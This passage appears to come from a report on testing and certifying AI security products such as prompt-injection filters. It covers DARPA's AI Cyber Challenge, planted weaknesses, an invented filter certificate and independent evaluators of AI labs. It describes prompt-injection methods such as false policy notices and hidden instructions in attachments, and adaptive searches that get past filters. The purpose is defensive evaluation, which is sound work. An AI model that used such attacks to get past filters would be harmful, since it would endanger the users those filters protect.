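The largest public trial with planted weaknesses is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its final in August 2025 tested seven automated systems that search open-source software for flaws and repair them. The method of planting weaknesses can also be applied to attackers on filters or malware classifiers, but the scores cannot, because the flaws were in ordinary code.

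DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers made most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old flaws instead of copying them so that the language models could not recall the answers from their training data. A few flaws in the set were real ones the organisers already knew about. Eight of the 48 scored software challenges contained no planted flaw, which is a useful control for any reference set. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model use for about 143 hours of work without human help.

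To estimate how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software. In three runs of up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer had missed. Combined with DARPA's total, this implies the following:

| Planted flaws | Total | Found by the seven systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach of the fuzzer | 34 | 32 (94%) |
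| Beyond the fuzzer | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| All | 63 | 54 (86%) |

The 76 per cent is the more impressive figure, since a laboratory could have found most of the easier flaws without any AI. A reference set containing only C programs would have made the fuzzer look far more capable, because it found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java.

The totals also combine the results of seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports finding 28 vulnerabilities, which is at most 44 per cent of the planted flaws. A laboratory that ran only this system could not claim the combined rate of 86 per cent. Even for all seven systems, finding 54 of 63 flaws gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 75 to 93 per cent. This calculation treats the flaws as independent, although five were the same kind of mistake in one long function.

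Some of the misses had little to do with skill. The systems in second and third place stopped reporting discoveries after the third and fourth of seven phases. A curve of their discoveries would flatten at that point, and a reader could easily conclude that they had found everything they could. One program with 47 large test modules filled up disks and memory. One flaw caused a crash only on the second attempt, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid discoveries. Qualification should count these failures, because an attacker that crashes in a real test finds nothing there either. The laboratory should report them separately, though, because fixing them requires better engineering, not a better model.

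Planted flaws can also hide one another. The organisers put six flaws behind a single entry point in a program that reads PDF files. A shallow flaw made the program hang repeatedly, which kept the systems from reaching two deeper ones. Planting only one weakness in each copy of the reference defence avoids this. The laboratory can combine several weaknesses in a separate test, which would be closer to a real product.

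Automatic grading was unreliable for repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent the inputs that triggered the flaws and asked it to fix them. Human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 repairs that had passed every automatic check. A laboratory that uses an attacker to confirm a vendor's repairs should expect similar mistakes, so its reference set needs known bad repairs as well as known weaknesses.

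Even the number of planted flaws needed correcting. Carney's award presentation, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, reported that the systems found 54 of 70, or 77 per cent. DARPA later reduced the total to 63, which raised the score by nine percentage points without any system finding another flaw.

### Why natural weaknesses may be harder to find

The systems found real flaws as well as planted ones, but this does not establish their detection rate for real flaws, because nobody knows how many remain in the 54 million lines of code they searched.

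An older experiment shows how large the difference between finding planted bugs and finding natural ones can be. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of computing time in total. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 test programs from a bug-finding competition, but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the same collection.

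Bundt and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the bugs' locations. The usual planting program runs the software on a sample input, follows the path it takes, and inserts bugs along that path. Fuzzers start from similar inputs, so they reach those places quickly, while natural bugs tend to lie further from the commonly used code. Many planted bugs also had a simple trigger. A few unused bytes of the input had to match a fixed number, which fuzzers can often extract from the program.

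The AI Cyber Challenge's handmade flaws were probably more realistic than those in the older experiment, whose fuzzers did not use language models. Today's detection rate for natural flaws may therefore be much closer to the rate for planted ones, but it still has to be measured. If an attacker finds 90 per cent of planted weaknesses but only 45 per cent of natural ones, a clean test should lower the buyer's estimate of the chance of a weakness from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. Using the rate for planted weaknesses would wrongly lower it to 9 per cent.

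Weaknesses planted in a filter could also be too hard to find. If the planted rule lets through any message containing a secret string of random letters, hardly any attacker without inside access will guess it, but a real filter is unlikely to have that weakness by accident. Leaving a kind of attack out of the filter's training data seems more realistic, because gaps in training data also cause natural weaknesses.

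The best references may be old products with weaknesses that people found in use. Vendors could give laboratories retired versions of their filters and reports of successful attacks that never became public. The attacker's score on these would be a more direct estimate of its performance on natural weaknesses. Dividing its miss rates on the two kinds of weakness gives the coincident-failure ratio. This sample still favours weaknesses that somebody found, so the attacker's true detection rate is probably lower.

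The reference network used to test autonomous network defenders also differs from a real network. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking that observations and the effects of actions in a simulator match those on real or emulated machines. The final qualification runs should therefore use real software, as DO-330's requirement to test a tool in its working environment would suggest.

### Leaked references and outdated attackers

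Any reference set loses value once attackers can train on it. Ghanem cites work by Ding and colleagues in which a code model scored 68 per cent on a popular vulnerability-detection test. The score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, fell to about 3 per cent after the researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. Duplicates and wrong labels both let a model appear competent without having learned the task.

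Developers can also fit a system to a reference set without noticing. Team Atlanta's system had a rule to skip repairs in any file with "fuzz" in its path, because in all the earlier challenges those files belonged to the test equipment. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that the organisers had begun to put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so the rule would have blocked all repairs in those projects. The final challenges did not use the prefix. If they had, and the team had missed the problem, Team Atlanta could have scored nothing for repairs in a competition it went on to win.

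Using a secret set of weaknesses and changing it regularly is a reasonable way to deal with an attacker that may have learned the answers. The laboratory could publish one set for practice, use a second for qualification and hold a third in reserve. After a fixed number of uses, it would publish the second set so that outsiders could check its quality. If an attacker finds 85 per cent of the weaknesses in the old set but only 50 per cent of equally hard ones in the new set, it has probably learned the old answers.

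Keeping the reference weaknesses secret takes some care. An attacker that keeps its successful texts between runs will already have the answers at the next qualification, so the laboratory has to restore the frozen version each time. If the attacker runs on a hosted model, the hosting company may see every reference weakness that the attacker finds. New weaknesses also require skilled labour, and automatically generating thousands of variants does not replace new ideas.

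Another objection is that attackers improve faster than laboratories can qualify them. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal found 22 planted flaws, out of a total of 59 according to Carney's presentation. A year later, in the final, the share had risen from 37 to 86 per cent. The flaws, budgets and participants had all changed, so these figures exaggerate or understate the real progress by an unknown amount. Even so, an attacker from the semifinal would clearly have been a poor choice by the final.

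An attacker's qualification remains accurate when a better attacker appears. If the frozen attacker found 80 per cent of a certain kind of weakness last year, it should still find about 80 per cent, though that may no longer be enough. A laboratory can run each important new attacker on the current secret set and withdraw the old one's qualification if the new one does much better. The cost seems manageable. Trail of Bits puts its own spending in the final at $39,600 and the winner's at $103,300, for dozens of large software projects. Repeated runs would multiply that, but much of the work is automatic once the reference set exists.

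The delay is more serious for a new kind of attack, because the set contains no examples of it. In the meantime, a laboratory can use an unqualified attacker and count its verified successes in full, but cannot count its failures until the attacker is qualified.

### Keeping a strong attacker safe

An attacker that reliably defeats security products would be useful to criminals, so a laboratory that keeps one becomes a target. The risk is greatest when the attacker has trained against a particular product with inside access. Until the vendor repairs the weaknesses and customers install the update, a stolen copy could work against every customer.

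DARPA required all seven teams in its challenge to release their systems. Zhang and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that the systems repair flaws as well as find them. They withhold the details of real flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed. The argument is weaker for an attacker that only writes attacks, because criminals can use those attacks at once, while vendors need time to train their filters on them. Smart card laboratories are closer to this situation, and their expert group keeps its detailed attack descriptions confidential.

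The harm from a stolen test attacker depends on what criminals can already do. Protecting the laboratory's copy achieves little if anyone can train an equally good attacker from a public model in a week. An attacker that finds weaknesses public ones miss is the most useful for certification, but it is also dangerous if stolen. Comparing the laboratory's attacker with others during qualification would help the laboratory decide how much protection each version needs.

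A laboratory can reduce the risk and still use the attacker by controlling access to it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each system ran on an isolated network that could reach only the competition's interface, the necessary software and the language models. A laboratory could do the same, which would also keep the attacker from hitting real systems by mistake. It could store the general attacker, the versions trained on particular products and the successful attacks separately from one another. It could also require two people to approve each run and keep a log that the attacker's operators cannot edit.

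After the test, the laboratory needs to keep the exact version of the attacker it used in order to reproduce a disputed result, but deleting that version would be safer. One compromise is to store it in an encrypted archive and divide the key between the laboratory and the certification body, so that neither can open it alone.

Small laboratories may not be able to protect a strong attacker. They could send frozen copies of products to a shared facility, which would run the attacker and return the results. Keeping the attacker in one place would make it easier to guard but more attractive to steal. A single attacker would also miss the same kinds of flaws in every product, so the facility would need at least two attackers that miss different things.

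## What a certificate should say and when it should lapse

After a test, the laboratory has to condense weeks of attacks into a page or two that a buyer can use. The wording matters because the same results can support very different claims.

### A certificate for one filter

The table shows what a certificate for a prompt-injection filter could contain. The product and figures are invented. A "search" is one run of the attacker from its frozen starting state. The run ends at the first success or after 1,000 attempts.

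| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Filter 4.2, build 1187, "strict" setting, detection rules of 2 November 2026 |
| Protected system | Email assistant 7 with its default language model; it can read and send email and edit the calendar |
| Threat model | An outsider who can email the user, sees only whether the assistant acted, and has 1,000 attempts |
| Attacker | Attacker A, frozen on 1 October 2026, with the outsider's access; in qualification it found 58% of moderately hard planted weaknesses and 3% of hard ones within 1,000 attempts |
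| Result: open commands | 0 of 100 searches succeeded (95% upper bound: 3.0%) |
| Result: false policy notices | 4 of 100 searches succeeded (95% upper bound: 8.9%) |
| Result: instructions in long attachments | 1 of 100 searches succeeded (95% upper bound: 4.7%) |
| False positives | 12 of 20,000 ordinary emails (0.06%); 31 of 2,000 outputs from software tools (1.6%) |
| Known gaps | Untested: images, attacks spread over several sessions, languages other than English. Unrepaired: some false policy notices |
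| Grader | A program that checks sent emails, the calendar and deleted files; two people reviewed 500 recorded failures and found no missed success |
| Dates | Tested 2–20 November 2026; issued 1 December 2026; expires 1 June 2027, or earlier if a listed trigger occurs |

In this test, 4 in 100 searches with false policy notices got through, and a buyer worried about one persistent outsider needs that figure. An advertisement could truthfully say instead that the tool "blocks 99.998% of attacks", because the 300 searches made almost 300,000 attempts and only five succeeded.

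A buyer can infer very little from the claim "blocks 99% of attacks" alone. It means only that some version of the filter, at some setting, missed 1 in 100 of some collection of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But if the test attacks came from a fixed list, the buyer can't use the figure to estimate even that. The buyer also can't tell how much legitimate email the filter blocks.

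With the full certificate, a buyer who uses the same assistant and settings can infer that another search by attacker A, using false policy notices, has at most about a 9 per cent chance of success. The buyer can also expect about six false alarms per 10,000 ordinary emails. The clean result for open commands offers limited reassurance, because the attacker field shows that the attacker finds only 3 per cent of hard weaknesses and so would probably have missed one. The certificate does not support conclusions about images or about a better attacker. The buyer also cannot average the three results into one risk figure without knowing how often real attackers use each method.

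The grader field also needs careful reading. If reviewers check 500 failures and find no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 1,800 missed successes in 300,000 attempts. The review is a weak check by itself, and the result depends mainly on whether the grading program detects every harm the claim covers.

The certificate should include the attacker's exact version, because one model name can cover systems of very different strength. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Part of the public disagreement about the model arose because evaluators had tested different versions. Some used an early version that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others used the much stronger version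 of April 2026.

### Changes to the filter and to the system behind it

A result can become outdated, most obviously when the filter is updated. Repeating 300 searches after every update would be impractical for a vendor that retrains its filter weekly, so the certificate should distinguish between kinds of change. A new dashboard cannot alter the filter's verdicts, so a written explanation from the vendor should be enough. A change to the model, rules or threshold requires new attacks.

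A short check of 30 searches has a 96 per cent chance of exposing an update that lets one search in ten succeed, but only a 26 per cent chance if the update lets one in a hundred succeed. Short checks can reasonably keep a certificate valid through a few small updates, but not indefinitely, because a series of small declines could pass every check.

Replacing the language model behind the filter does not change what the filter flags, but it does change what happens when the filter misses an attack. For example, the adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard much more often with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent than with GPT-5 Mini. New permissions also matter because a missed instruction does more damage once the assistant can make payments.

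A laboratory can still use some of its evidence after the model changes if it recorded the filter's verdicts separately from the harm. It can replay the texts that got past the filter to see which ones the new model obeys. It still needs to run new searches, because the attacker shaped those texts to work on the old model.

### Expiry by attacker strength

A certificate can also become obsolete while the filter and everything around it stay the same, because AI attackers improve. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit known software flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

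An expiry date relies on a forecast of attackers' progress, which can be off by many months. Suppose a certification body chose a 12-month expiry because it expected attackers to outgrow the test by then. A model seven months ahead of trend would outgrow it in month five. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, this would happen in month nine or a month before the certificate was issued.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability.

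Neither result directly measures the ability to write a prompt injection, so a jump in Epoch AI's index should lead to a new test of the filter, not cancel its certificate. Better exploitation bears more directly on the known gaps. Laboratories accept some weaknesses because they seem too hard to exploit, but a model that is good at exploitation may be able to use them even if it finds no new ones.

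Trend-based forecasts have also become outdated quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. Over the term of a six-month certificate, capability would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the slower rate and 2.4 at the faster one.

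A better trigger would be how well attackers perform on the task itself. The laboratory could run each important new model on the reference defences used to qualify attacker A, and the certificate could lapse when a widely available attacker finds, for example, 75 per cent of the moderately hard weaknesses instead of 58. The certificate would have to specify the test and threshold in advance, or the vendor and laboratory would argue about every new model.

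"Widely available" matters because companies restrict access to some of their strongest models. In a later post, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 had cyber capabilities between those of two Claude models released four to seven months earlier. A retest could therefore start when a restricted model crosses the threshold, and the certificate could end when an open one does. The delay between the two isn't guaranteed, and a claim that covers attackers with access to restricted models should not depend on it.

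Falling prices can weaken a certificate even without a better model. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, estimates that the cost of equivalent analysis falls roughly tenfold with each new generation of models. If the outsider is limited only by money, a budget that once bought 1,000 attempts would then buy 10,000. In the invented qualification figures for attacker A, that would raise its detection of moderately hard weaknesses from 58 to 84 per cent. This problem does not arise if the live service enforces a limit on the number of attempts.

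### How the European scheme maintains certificates

EUCC, the European Common Criteria scheme, already has a process for maintaining certificates, called assurance continuity. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026), certificates typically last five years but apply only to one version of a product in one configuration. Any change, including a security patch, formally affects the certificate and requires a revision involving the vendor, the laboratory and the certification body. The three researchers, who work for Italy's national cybersecurity agency, call this process onerous.

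New vulnerabilities start a similar process even if the product has not changed. The certificate holder should first establish whether the vulnerability applies to the product. If it does, the evaluators score its attack potential. If the vulnerability is residual, the certificate can stand. Otherwise, the evaluators check whether the attack works, and if it does, the vendor has to mitigate the vulnerability.

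This procedure could handle an attacker who has become stronger. On the scale for ordinary IT products, a certificate at the scheme's lower level, "substantial", covers attacks that score up to 9 points, so an attack that scored 12 at certification was residual. If a rented model later reduces the time and expertise needed and the score falls to 8, the attack is no longer residual, even though the product hasn't changed. Evaluators would have to rescore old residual vulnerabilities whenever attack tools improve, as well as score new vulnerabilities.

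The volume of reports is a practical obstacle. Malacario and colleagues count 40,704 entries added in 2024 to CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, or about 111 a day. Only a few apply to any one product, but somebody has to sort through them all. Malacario and colleagues propose calculating the attack score automatically from the severity rating that usually accompanies an entry.

That would help little with filters, because the list will often have no entry for a new phrasing that defeats a filter. A scheme for filters would need its own channel for reports from customers and researchers, and a rule for deciding when several reports describe the same weakness.

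### Monitoring and revocation

Singh shows that a one-time test cannot limit the harm that may occur after observation ends. Certification therefore has to continue in some form while customers use the product, and the obvious way to do this is to check a sample of what the filter lets through.

Random sampling is a slow way to find missed attacks. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 emails a day, of which 50 are attacks, and the filter misses 1 attack in 1,000, or one every 20 days on average. Staff who review a random 1 per cent of the emails that pass the filter will find a missed attack about once every five and a half years. If a new attack method raises the miss rate to 10 per cent, the filter misses five attacks a day, and the same review takes about 20 days on average to find the first.

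Monitoring the assistant's actions is more promising, because deleted files and emails to unfamiliar addresses are much rarer than incoming messages. Customers can also send a few known attacks through the live system every day. If the filter suddenly lets them through, it has probably changed or stopped working. This check is fast and costs little, but it detects only a loss of protection against known attacks, and a vendor could train the filter to recognise the test messages.

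The speed of real attacks is a reason not to rely on scheduled retests. CERT-EU cites Google's estimate that in 2018 attackers first used a software flaw 63 days after its patch was released, on average, and that they now do so seven days before the release. Companies usually take 30 to 60 days to install patches. These figures concern ordinary software flaws, and a vendor can update a hosted filter much faster. Even so, a retest every six months could leave a new weakness open for most of that time.

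The certification body then has to decide which discoveries justify suspending a certificate. A single successful attack in use does not contradict the example certificate, whose results already include four successful searches with false policy notices. But if other people can copy the successful text, anyone who has it may succeed on the first attempt until the vendor repairs the weakness, so the estimate for a new search no longer describes the danger. It would be reasonable to suspend the certificate for that kind of attack and restore it after the filter has withstood both the original text and new variants.

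Suspending a certificate can also leave some customers worse off, because they may switch off a filter that still stops most attacks. The suspension notice should therefore include an interim measure, such as requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends email. The notice also has to reach customers, so the certification body could publish each certificate's status in a form that the product's control panel checks automatically.

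### Who pays the auditor and who may publish

All these decisions depend on the laboratory being free to report bad results. Because the vendor normally pays for the test, a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. Vendors can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a filter has a serious weakness and each of three laboratories has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. A vendor that commissions all three tests has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable result, which it can publish while withholding the rest. Registering every test before it starts, and publishing the outcome even if the vendor withdraws, would remove most of this advantage.

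The certification body or the laboratory should also choose the attacker, since a vendor could pick the one it had trained its filter against.

AI developers have recently had to negotiate similar questions with outside evaluators, who assess models and safety practices rather than certify security products. Their agreements show which terms are hard to settle. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about revealing trade secrets.

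One unsettled question is who should pay for evaluations. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. A pooled fund would suit product certification well. Every vendor would pay a fee, and the certification body would assign the laboratory. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

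In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In November, OpenAI announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table compares the main conditions.

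| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | What each assessment needs; for Transluce, OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None for METR's October assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | METR publishes without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request redactions |
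| Unreleased models | No general ban announced | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can reveal that redactions occurred and whether its findings depend on them | Transluce and Apollo can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms on access are better than OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same criticism from AI safety researchers.

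Even when an assessor has broad access, the public may not see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

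Mowshowitz quotes a useful safeguard from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. A less helpful condition prevents Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

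Several of these terms would work for security products. Transluce will publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. A laboratory could likewise publish its requests for a filter's scores and internal parameters, and which of them the vendor refused. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a security product, the full report could go to the certification body, which could also settle disputes over redactions and would be more independent of the vendor than a committee of the vendor's board. A ban on publishing results for unreleased versions would do less harm here, provided the public register still shows that a test took place, because customers do not use those versions.

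### What to tell buyers without helping attackers

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the argument also applies to filters. If laboratories publish only "pass", nobody can tell when one of them uses a weak attacker, and good laboratories cannot show that they are better.

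The strongest reason for secrecy is that publishing a filter's known gaps shows attackers where to concentrate their attempts. Suppose a filter handles one of ten attack methods badly, and each attempt with that method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. An outsider who has 1,000 attempts but doesn't know which method it is can divide them equally among the ten, for a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. If the certificate identifies the method, the outsider can use all 1,000 attempts on it, and the chance rises to 63 per cent.

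But the buyer can act on the same information. A company that knows nobody tested the filter on images can stop the assistant from reading images, and then the disclosure doesn't help the attacker. Without the disclosure, the company might leave image reading on for years. Attackers also need the disclosure less than buyers do, because they can probe the filter themselves and most buyers cannot test it.

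The public certificate should therefore give buyers the product version, attack budget, counts, false positives and a list of untested attack types. If a known weakness has not been repaired, the certificate can name its general type and a precaution, and the certification body can keep the working attack texts confidential until the vendor repairs it. After a deadline, perhaps 90 days, the laboratory should be allowed to publish more detail even if the vendor has done nothing. Otherwise a vendor could keep a weakness confidential by never repairing it.
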